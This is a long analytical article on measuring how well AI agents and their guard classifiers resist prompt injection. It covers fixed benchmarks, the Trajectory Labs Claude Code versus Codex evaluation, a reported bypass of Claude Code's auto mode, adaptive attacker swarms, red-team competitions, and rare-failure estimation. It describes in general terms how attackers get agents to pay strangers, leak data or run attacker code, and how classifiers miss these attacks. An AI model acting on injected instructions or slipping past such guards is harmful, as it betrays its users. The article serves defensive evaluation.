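The mix of tasks in a set also affects the average. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from tasks in which the agent operates a graphical screen, and very few came from coding or calling tools directly. The difference was larger in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment but failed on 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical one. That model would have scored very well on a set of mostly coding tasks. If the bookkeeper's assistant pays invoices by clicking through a bank's website, the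 firm needs the failure rate for graphical tasks.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the set of attacks. On Gray Swan's July set, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. In the browser test, however, the unguarded Mythos 5 failed about thirty times as often as Sonnet 5.

Comparisons between developers have all these problems and others. In Gray Swan's July test, single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic notes that Gray Swan ran Claude without extra safeguards but reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may include them. If they do, the gap between the models themselves may be wider than the measured one. The comparison was unfair to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because contestants had developed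 some of the attacks on that model. Anthropic therefore warned readers not to compare Gemini's score with the rest, and in September it stopped reporting results for models that the competitions had targeted.

Models can at least be compared within Gray Swan's set, because they all face the same attacks. Anthropic's 3.70% browser result comes from the company's own scenarios, run in its own product, so that figure can't be compared with another developer's percentage from a different set of attacks.

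Fixed sets also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer distinguished one model from the next. High scores don't prove that a model is safe, and Anthropic cautions that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may handle familiar patterns and still fail on new ones.

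### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

One carefully built fixed test compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned it in July 2026 from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm in real life, for example by leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details. The attackers had refined their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than any of the models tested.

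Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex with and without their automatic reviewers, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Anthropic published the results as percentages, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit those percentages, assuming the unguarded Claude average covers the same three models as the guarded result.

| Product | Successes without the reviewer | Successes with the reviewer |
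|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 2 of 2,160 (0.09%) | 0 of 2,160 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 of 720 (19.03%) | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |

Each Claude model faced 720 attempts in auto mode. If the runs were independent, the rule for clean runs puts a model's failure rate below 0.42% with 95% confidence after no successes in 720 attempts. If ten runs of the same scenario provide no more information than one, the effective sample shrinks to 72 and the bound rises to 4.1%. Pooling the results for the three models doesn't help much, because the models faced the same 72 scenarios and come from the same developer.

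The bookkeeper's firm can accept a failure rate of 1%, so a clean result in this test would be good enough under the generous bound of 0.4% but not under the cautious bound of 4.1%. Neither bound is low enough for the imaginary vendor that faces 1,000 attacks a day. Even if its attackers used only attacks like these, a clean result would be compatible with four incidents a day under the generous bound and 41 under the cautious one.

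The evaluation is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection. Without auto mode, the three Claude models failed only twice in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both failures occurred in the unguarded runs. The browser test is much better evidence that auto mode works, because the guard had hundreds of otherwise successful attacks to stop.

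The evaluation provides more evidence about OpenAI's reviewer. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42, stopping about 69% of those that would otherwise have worked. Codex still had the higher failure rate because its underlying model was easier to fool.

The difference between the two products is probably real for these attacks. Each scenario could contribute at most ten successes, so the 42 successful attacks on Codex came from at least five scenarios, and Claude in auto mode had no failures in any of them. If each product had been equally likely to do worse in each of those scenarios, the chance of Codex doing worse in all five would be one in 32.

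It is less certain how far the difference extends beyond this test. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it in an announcement promoting auto mode. Using Opus 4.7 as the practice target could have either favored or hurt the newer Claude models, because they may share some of its weaknesses, but Anthropic has also had time to train them against attacks that worked on it. Trajectory Labs also configured the models differently, running GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a setting called "high".

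Both products also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs wrote, which gave them the same tools but left out any protection built into the companies' own Chrome extensions. Anthropic acknowledges that the results measure the underlying models more than the full set of safeguards a customer might have. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement.

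The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either reviewer, so the table doesn't show how much legitimate work they blocked. The nearest figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but doesn't say how many of the blocks were justified.

The result also applies only to the versions that were current on 17 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the document. Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An operator running one of these newer models can take the July test as encouraging, but can't count it as 720 clean trials of its own agent.

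### An attack from outside the set

In August 2026, weeks after the evaluation, Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, measured in samples of five runs. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few cases auto mode made the outcome worse by blocking the agent's own efforts to stop the harmful code.

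Five runs are enough for this purpose, though they are far fewer than 720. If an attack succeeds in three of five runs, a tester can be 95% confident that it works at least 19% of the time, and four successes raise that figure to 34%. A handful of trials can therefore show that a particular attack often works, while showing that a failure rate is very low takes millions.

According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort measure, not a guarantee. The company had likewise said in its announcement earlier that month that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classification. The same is true of any probabilistic guard, so the absence of successful attacks in the July evaluation doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail.

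For an operator, Rehberger's attack counts as a failure of the guard, because it ran a stranger's code on the user's computer, and auto mode is supposed to block dangerous actions whatever led the agent to attempt them. But the attack arguably wasn't a classic prompt injection, in which planted text gives the agent an order that conflicts with the user's. It misled the agent about what its own action would do. If so, it falls outside what Trajectory Labs set out to measure and doesn't contradict the result.

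Both results can be true because an attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action and the classifier allows it. In the July evaluation, the model provided nearly all the protection, and the classifier rarely had to act. Apollo bypassed the model by writing the harmful actions into the sessions itself, and the improved classifier missed 7% of them. In the study with 1,053 testers, where the dangerous commands also reached the classifier directly, the classifier missed 11%. If an attack looks harmless to the model, only the classifier can stop it. The classifier has known gaps, and Rehberger needed to find only one of them.

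Averaging over a fixed set of attacks would also have hidden most of the danger. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and run it ten times, six to eight successes in 730 attempts would have raised the published failure rate from zero to about 1%, which a reader would probably still have found reassuring.

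## Tests by attackers who adapt

In an adaptive test, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, sees the outcome of each try and revises the attack before the next one. Real attackers can do the same. A thief whose hostile invoice fails can rewrite it and send another. Guards with excellent results on fixed sets of attacks have often failed most of the time against attackers who adapt.

### What the attacker can see

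To test the bookkeeper's assistant this way, a tester sets up a simulated mailbox and payment account and leaves a blank in one invoice. The attacker writes an attack in the blank, the assistant processes the invoice, and the attacker learns whether the money moved. This repeats until an attack works or the attacker runs out of tries. In automated tests, a language model writes the attacks and can try hundreds per scenario.

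Researchers use "adaptive" in two ways, as He, Wang and colleagues note in *PIPETTE* (2026). In machine learning it has usually meant an attacker who knows how the defence works, and in security one who revises the attack after each try. Knowing how the defence works can help an attacker a good deal. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions. Their automated attacker beat it in 76% of cases without knowing the design, and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

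The amount of feedback an attacker gets also matters. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave an attacking model up to 150 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in eight scenarios when it could read the reasoning of its target, Gemini 4 Argon, and in none when the reasoning was hidden.

Anthropic describes its own adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and every failed attempt may give them away. This is a fair point about the bookkeeper's firm, whose mailbox no outsider has seen, but an attacker who buys the same assistant can practise in private and then send the firm only the attack that worked.

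### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the team chose whichever of its automated methods seemed most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and did not tightly limit computing power. People checked the apparent successes by hand to exclude any that had only fooled the grader.

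Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks more than 90% of the time. Two that add reminders or markings to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The failure rate of SecAlign, the version of Llama with extra training, rose from 2% against fixed attacks to 96% against adaptive ones. Three of the four classifiers missed more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%.

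These are success rates at the end of a search, so they can't be compared with a rate per attempt. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each original paper's test procedure and the procedures differed. The results do show that a rate of 1% or 2% on a fixed test set may be almost useless for predicting how a guard will perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

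The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. But the other 31% matters more to a guard's developer, because those scenarios would have looked safe if they had been tested only with the automated search.

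### Public competitions

Gray Swan has held larger contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with prize money and a live leaderboard, in which participants attacked AI agents. The organisers added successful attacks to the benchmark that Anthropic has since retired.

The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored a later competition that focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which harmful action they had to cause, but not which model they were attacking.

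Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them.

The 0.5% understates how often the agent took harmful actions, because the competition defined success unusually strictly. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Opus 4.5 hid only about 24% of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Disclosure helps a bookkeeper whose assistant has just paid a stranger, but it doesn't reverse the payment.

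Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so this steady rise may partly reflect repeated use of the same weaknesses rather than the discovery of new ones. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such groups, and in four of them a single participant had written every attack. The models would have looked safer if those four people had not taken part.

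The contest's organisers also reran a sample of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with a strong model could therefore learn very little from passing a large test made of attacks collected from weak models.

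Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its newer three-week bounty covers the complete agent products that customers use. The models have improved. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail against fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition, and that human testing may be close to no longer distinguishing between models.

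### The 6,000-email challenge

In Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge, about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from his assistant, which looks like strong evidence in the other direction. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its main protection was a short set of instructions not to reveal credentials or obey commands in emails. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) reports that 4,000 messages from 1,600 senders arrived in the first three days. Willison (2026) writes that the volume of mail got the assistant's Google account suspended.

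The senders could revise their attacks but got little feedback. The assistant was told not to reply without its owner's approval, and the rules on the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), treated getting any reply as an achievement. The public log showed each message's sender and time but not its content. Someone whose email failed couldn't tell whether it had nearly worked. The rules also allowed people to write attacks with software but not to send them automatically in bulk.

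The 0.05% upper bound for this result is calculated as if all 6,000 emails were independent. Emails from the same person are probably similar, and counting each of the roughly 2,000 participants once raises the bound to 0.15%. Both bounds apply only to attackers like these participants, with as little feedback as they had.

All the emails were also aimed at one assistant with one secret, so the challenge tested only one scenario. Opus 4.6 did far worse in other tests. Superalign, citing Anthropic's tests, reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 tries per scenario succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

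### Success within k attempts

A persistent attacker's chances depend on how the success rate grows with the number of tries. If each try succeeded with the same probability p, independently of the others, then

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Published results are lower than this formula predicts, sometimes much lower. The table includes figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Anthropic's July results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's set of 28 scenarios. The tests differ, so the rows aren't a ranking of the models.

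| Model | Success at one try | Number of tries | Success within that many | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.6% | 100 | 4.8% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

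Each further try on Gray Swan's set uses another ready-made attack rather than a revised one. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate within 15 tries of any model in that comparison. The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

### Weak spots behind an average

The last two columns differ mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has success rate pᵢ, the probability of success within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. Extra attempts add little in scenarios where the attacker would have succeeded anyway, and nothing where attacks never succeed. The result is therefore lower than if the average success rate were used in the formula for every scenario, unless all scenarios are equally hard.

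A simple example gives figures close to those for Mythos Preview. Suppose a test has 20 scenarios, and the agent fails 12% of the time in one of them and never in the other 19. The average failure rate per try is 0.6%. After 100 tries at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak scenario and in none of the others, so the success rate within 100 tries is 5%, while the formula predicts 45%.

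A result of 5% instead of 45% is good news if the attacker can't choose the scenario. But an attacker who finds the weak scenario succeeds on 12% of tries and has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Someone who knew only the average success rate would have estimated that ten-try chance at 6%. The bookkeeper's firm runs a single kind of task, and it can't tell from either published number whether that task resembles the 19 safe scenarios or the weak one.

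Anthropic's screen-operating tests provide direct evidence of such weak spots, because the company reports results by scenario as well as by attempt. An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 and succeeded 15 times, or 0.54%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker should have broken about two thirds of the scenarios, but all 15 successes came from a single scenario, where the rate was 7.5%.

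Anthropic's probes reduced the 15 successes to seven, again all in a single scenario. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the success rate per attempt fell by about half, but a persistent attacker's chances in that scenario fell much less. If attempts within it are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts fell from 98% to 83%.

A scenario where every attack was blocked isn't necessarily safe. The 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6 is consistent with attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios, which would leave three where none did. After 200 unsuccessful attacks in a scenario, the guard's failure rate there could still be as high as 1.5%, even if the attacks were a random sample.

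A flat curve can come from differences between scenarios, but it can also come from an attacker that gets stuck on one idea, so that its later tries fail for the same reason as its first. In the first case, the remaining scenarios are hard to break because the guard works well on them, while in the second, a better attacker will break them. Testers can't tell which case they have from the curve alone, so they have to try a different attacker.

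### Stronger attackers, same target

Kurakin and colleagues tested the same targets against attackers built on different models. Each attacker is a group of 16 agents, all running the same model, that share notes and can make up to 320 tries per scenario between them. The table gives the share of the 100 scenarios that each attacker broke within 150 tries.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
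|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The first three attackers broke no scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. A tester who stopped there and applied the rule for clean runs to 100 scenarios would have concluded that fewer than 3% were breakable. The fourth attacker, a copy of Gemini 4 Argon, broke 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320.

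That increase is steeper than independent tries would produce. If 150 tries break 13% of scenarios and every scenario is equally hard, 320 tries should break about 26%. If some scenarios are harder than others, the expected figure is lower. The attackers may have learned as they went, but with only 100 scenarios the excess could be chance.

Learning from one scenario to the next seemed to help the agents, which could consult a file of strategies that had worked before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the strongest attacker broke 66% of scenarios when the file stayed fixed, and 95% when it started with an empty file and added each new success. Tests that reset the attacker after every scenario miss this advantage, which a criminal attacking one company after another would have.

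The 34% is probably too pessimistic for an operator worried about payments. The team deliberately chose harmless goals, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. A model that ignores instructions to steal but follows ones that seem harmless fails this test. Kurakin and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an agent shouldn't follow a stranger's instructions at all, and that an attacker may be able to combine harmless steps into a harmful result. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 tries at each.

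### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers also use adaptive attackers to improve their guards. They collect the attacks that work, then train the model to resist them. But He and colleagues found that a large collection may contain the same few attacks many times over.

One study compared two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The copy retrained on PISmith's larger collection did worse, with a failure rate of 47.5% against the most effective of the three, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

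Those percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, according to Zorz in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The eight-task difference could also be due to chance. The larger collection of attacks gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. The experiment suggests that more attacks don't guarantee a stronger guard, but it is weaker evidence that they make the guard worse.

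He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, it earns the most reward by using it everywhere. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so rephrasing an old trick counts as variety. To check, the researchers had a language model sort the attacks by technique and rate, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.2 early in the run, and PISmith's stopped improving too. He and colleagues' own program, which earns extra reward for new techniques, reached about 0.6.

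Repeated techniques also make any failure rate that a developer calculates from such a collection less reliable. If a retrained guard stopped all 7,132 attacks and each counted as an independent trial, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.04%. If the collection contained only 30 distinct techniques, and attacks using the same technique always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 9.5%.

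Training on the more varied collection with a different method gave better results. Attackers with about 250 tries per task broke between 0% and 10% of the same 40 tasks, depending on the model. But a small model wrote those attacks, and the Google DeepMind results suggest that a stronger model might have broken more tasks.

Apollo Research's exercise on Claude Code's auto mode followed the same cycle of attack and repair, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo measured the improvement by running the same attacks on the old and new classifiers, so the 7% doesn't reflect attacks it might have devised after studying the new one. Anthropic also cautions that the figure isn't a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

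### A lower bound on the worst case

If an adaptive attacker succeeds, the guard's worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the rate at which that attack works, because somebody else could find the same attack. If the attacker fails, the worst case could still be anything up to 100%. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

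The rule for clean runs doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker's attempts, because it requires a random sample. Each attempt depends on the ones before it, and all of them are limited to ideas that this attacker can come up with. Gemini 4 Argon's record went from no broken scenarios to 34 in 100 without any change to the model.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their competition results as an upper bound, since participants saw far more of the target than a real attacker would. That holds for attackers with the same skill and patience but less information, but not for someone more skilled or for a program that can make 320 tries automatically. At a dollar a try, those would cost $320, a small investment for someone after a $100,000 payment.

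Adaptive tests are therefore much better at ruling guards out than at approving them. One attack that keeps working is enough to reject a guard, but failed attacks can't justify accepting one, however many there are, though researchers have methods for extrapolating from a few hundred tries to many more. The tests can also compare two guards if the same attackers get the same information and number of tries against each. A published figure that leaves out any of these conditions is hard to use, since changing only the attacker changed the result from 0% to 13%.

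## Estimating rates too small to sample

To measure a failure rate by ordinary sampling, rather than only show that it is below a limit, a tester has to wait for failures to happen. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and chance moves that count up or down by about √(np). The estimate therefore has a

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(np)

Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate with 10% precision takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs. At eight cents per attempt, as in Irarrázaval's challenge, those runs would cost $8 million, over thirty times as much as the 3 million clean runs that would show the rate is below one in a million. A tester who stops after one million runs has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and in that case can't tell a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

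Researchers have borrowed methods from physics and statistics that need far fewer runs. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting make failures common in the test, then correct for this. Activation-based estimates and extreme-value forecasts extrapolate from a set of runs, even if none of those runs failed. All these methods need a fixed source of randomness, either a rule for generating inputs or a single prompt that the model answers many times.

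### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from an altered distribution q in which failures are common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability of run x in the real system and q(x) is its probability in the altered one, then

failure rate = average over runs from q of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × (1 if x is a failure, 0 if not)

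Suppose one particular hostile invoice makes the bookkeeper's assistant pay the attacker once in a million runs. The tester alters the model so that it pays the attacker half the time. Each failure is now 500,000 times as likely, so the tester counts each one as 1/500,000 of a failure. If 1,000 runs produce 500 failures, the estimate is 500 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is about 3%, and ordinary sampling would need a billion runs to match that.

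This works so well because the alteration makes every failure more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that the assistant can fail in two ways. Once in 10 million runs it copies the attacker's account number straight into a payment, and nine times in 10 million it first "corrects" the supplier's record and then pays. If the alteration makes only the direct payment common, 1,000 runs will almost always contain plenty of direct payments and no corrected records. The estimate will then be ten times too low and will hardly change from one test to the next. It is right on average only because about one test in 1,100 includes a corrected record at full weight, which gives an estimate of roughly one in a thousand. Yang and colleagues warn that a route to failure missing from the sample can't be detected from the sample's weights.

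*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a benchmark with known answers, which is the starting point for this work on language models. The benchmark used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight rules for generating inputs, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words drawn independently at their usual frequencies. The rare event was a model choosing a particular target token as its top choice for the next token. The models always gave their top choice, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

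To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per rule. They picked up to 256 target tokens per rule with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method got roughly 65,536 model calls per target, and with that many calls, ordinary sampling would produce the target less than once on average.

Two methods can make the target more common in the sample. The first works out which tokens in each position tend to raise the target's score and samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending longer on inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

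### Estimates from the network's internal values

Both searches fail if nobody can find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a fixed-length code. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the hash function behaves like a random one. Wu and Hilton therefore also developed methods that estimate the probability from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without needing to find a failure.

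Their main method of this kind records the last activations before the output for 65,536 random inputs. It splits each record into two parts, the component that matters most for producing the target and the remainder. It then combines every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent, and counts how many of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target.

Suppose a failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs in one input in a thousand. The sample contains about 66 of each, so about 4,300 of the 4.3 billion combinations are failures. The estimated failure rate is therefore one in a million, even if none of the real inputs failed. The estimate is too low if the two unusual values tend to occur together, and too high if they tend to exclude each other. Wu and Hilton found that using many more samples improved the method only up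 to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. They attribute this to the method's assumption that the two parts are independent.

The next table shows the typical factor by which each method missed the true probability, calculated from its squared error on a logarithmic scale. The bell-curve method assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. The last row gives the error from using the best single number for every token, which is about as low as ordinary sampling could achieve.

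| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| One number for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The best method for the four-layer model was typically off by a factor of five, so if it estimated a rate of one in a million, the true rate could easily be one in 200,000 or one in 5 million. Errors in practice would likely be larger, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known answers, and someone testing a real guard has no known answers to fit.

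### Rare outputs from a single prompt

A tester can also keep the prompt the same and estimate how often random sampling of the model's words produces a rare output. For the bookkeeper's firm, this would mean processing the same hostile invoice many times.

Dorman and colleagues studied an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, always starting from the same 16 tokens. They estimated how often a story would be very hard to read, as scored by a formula based on word and sentence length. To get more of these stories, they cut an existing one at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured extreme scores. They repeated this while varying how strongly the rule favoured extreme scores, and combined the results using importance weights.

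The method generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples would, but it reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those samples could. In the extreme tail, however, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the team doubled the length of the runs, so they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The method also supplied examples of the rare behaviour. In many of the hardest stories, the model got stuck repeating a syllable, a pattern that a developer could detect easily.

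Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make harmful answers more common by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. They choose the vector's strength on a subset of the queries, then correct for its effect with importance weights. According to Yang and colleagues, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful answers with probabilities around one in 10,000.

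Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model instead. The training rewards the copy for moving towards the failure and penalises it for departing from the original model's word choices. The penalty increases if the importance weights become too uneven. The failure itself is too rare to supply a training signal, so the tester has to find a related quantity that they can already measure in the model. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the tester could use the probability of a delete command. The copy will then issue many delete commands without the necessary permissions. These waste samples but don't distort the estimate, because the final count includes only real failures.

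Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. The tests covered more than 300 events, most of them the appearance of a given token in an output of at most 50 tokens. For such events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even including the computation used for retraining. Once they had trained the copy of GPT-2, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

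The method suits these events because its training signal, the token's own probability, closely matches the event. Errors grew in preliminary experiments where the match was looser. Many guard failures would be harder to track. For example, an agent can leak private data in a paraphrase that contains no particular token.

### Multilevel splitting

A tester can also approach a rare failure in stages. One in a million is six successive steps of one in ten:

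P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given level 5)

The tester needs a score for how close a run came to failing. Out of 1,000 runs, the tester keeps the 100 with the highest scores and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The tester then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that lowers a run's score below the level already reached. The tester selects the 100 highest-scoring runs again and repeats the process. If the sixth selection consists of failures, the estimated failure rate is one tenth to the sixth power, or one in a million.

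Under ideal conditions, where the random changes make the copies independent, six rounds of 1,000 runs give a relative error of about 23%. Reducing the error to 10% takes around 32,000 runs in total, compared with 100 million for ordinary sampling. If the scoring is poor, though, the tester may throw away runs that were on an unusual route to failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations because text is hard to change in small random steps. Parulekar and Liu use Wu and Hilton's models, inputs and target tokens. They fit a distribution to the activations that random inputs produce, choosing one that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does. Splitting then estimates the probability that an activation drawn from this distribution would make the target token the model's top choice. The score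 is the target's margin over the highest-ranked other token. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, and some of the generated activations may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu caution that their estimates are "not certified bounds on harmful behavior".

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting while the model is generating a response. At regular checkpoints they group the unfinished responses, using the model's activations early on and a harmfulness score later. They give each group about the same number of copies and adjust the copies' weights to keep the group's total unchanged. Unusual beginnings that may lead to harmful responses then get more continuations than in ordinary sampling. All the text comes from the unaltered model, and the estimate is right on average for any choice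 of groups, although poor groups make it noisier.

The first test used a 33-million-parameter story model and an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 runs. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while a version that used only the harmfulness score was less than half as efficient. Even for the best version, the standard deviation across 40 repetitions was about one and a half times the estimate. Two competing methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, had larger standard deviations than ordinary sampling would have with the same number of samples.

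Liu and colleagues also compare each method's average estimate with a reference value. The error was 35% for Angell and colleagues' method and ranged from 1% to 73% for Liu and colleagues' own versions, with the largest error coming from random grouping of the responses. The reference value comes from about a million ordinary samples, of which only about 13 can have been toxic. Its own relative error is therefore roughly 28%, so most of these differences mean little.

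The largest models tested were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both prompted with harmful requests. For three categories of requests to the Llama model, the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and the method's average estimates were within 14% to 26% of them. Ordinary sampling can measure such rates to within 10% in 40,000 runs or fewer, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work at one in a million.

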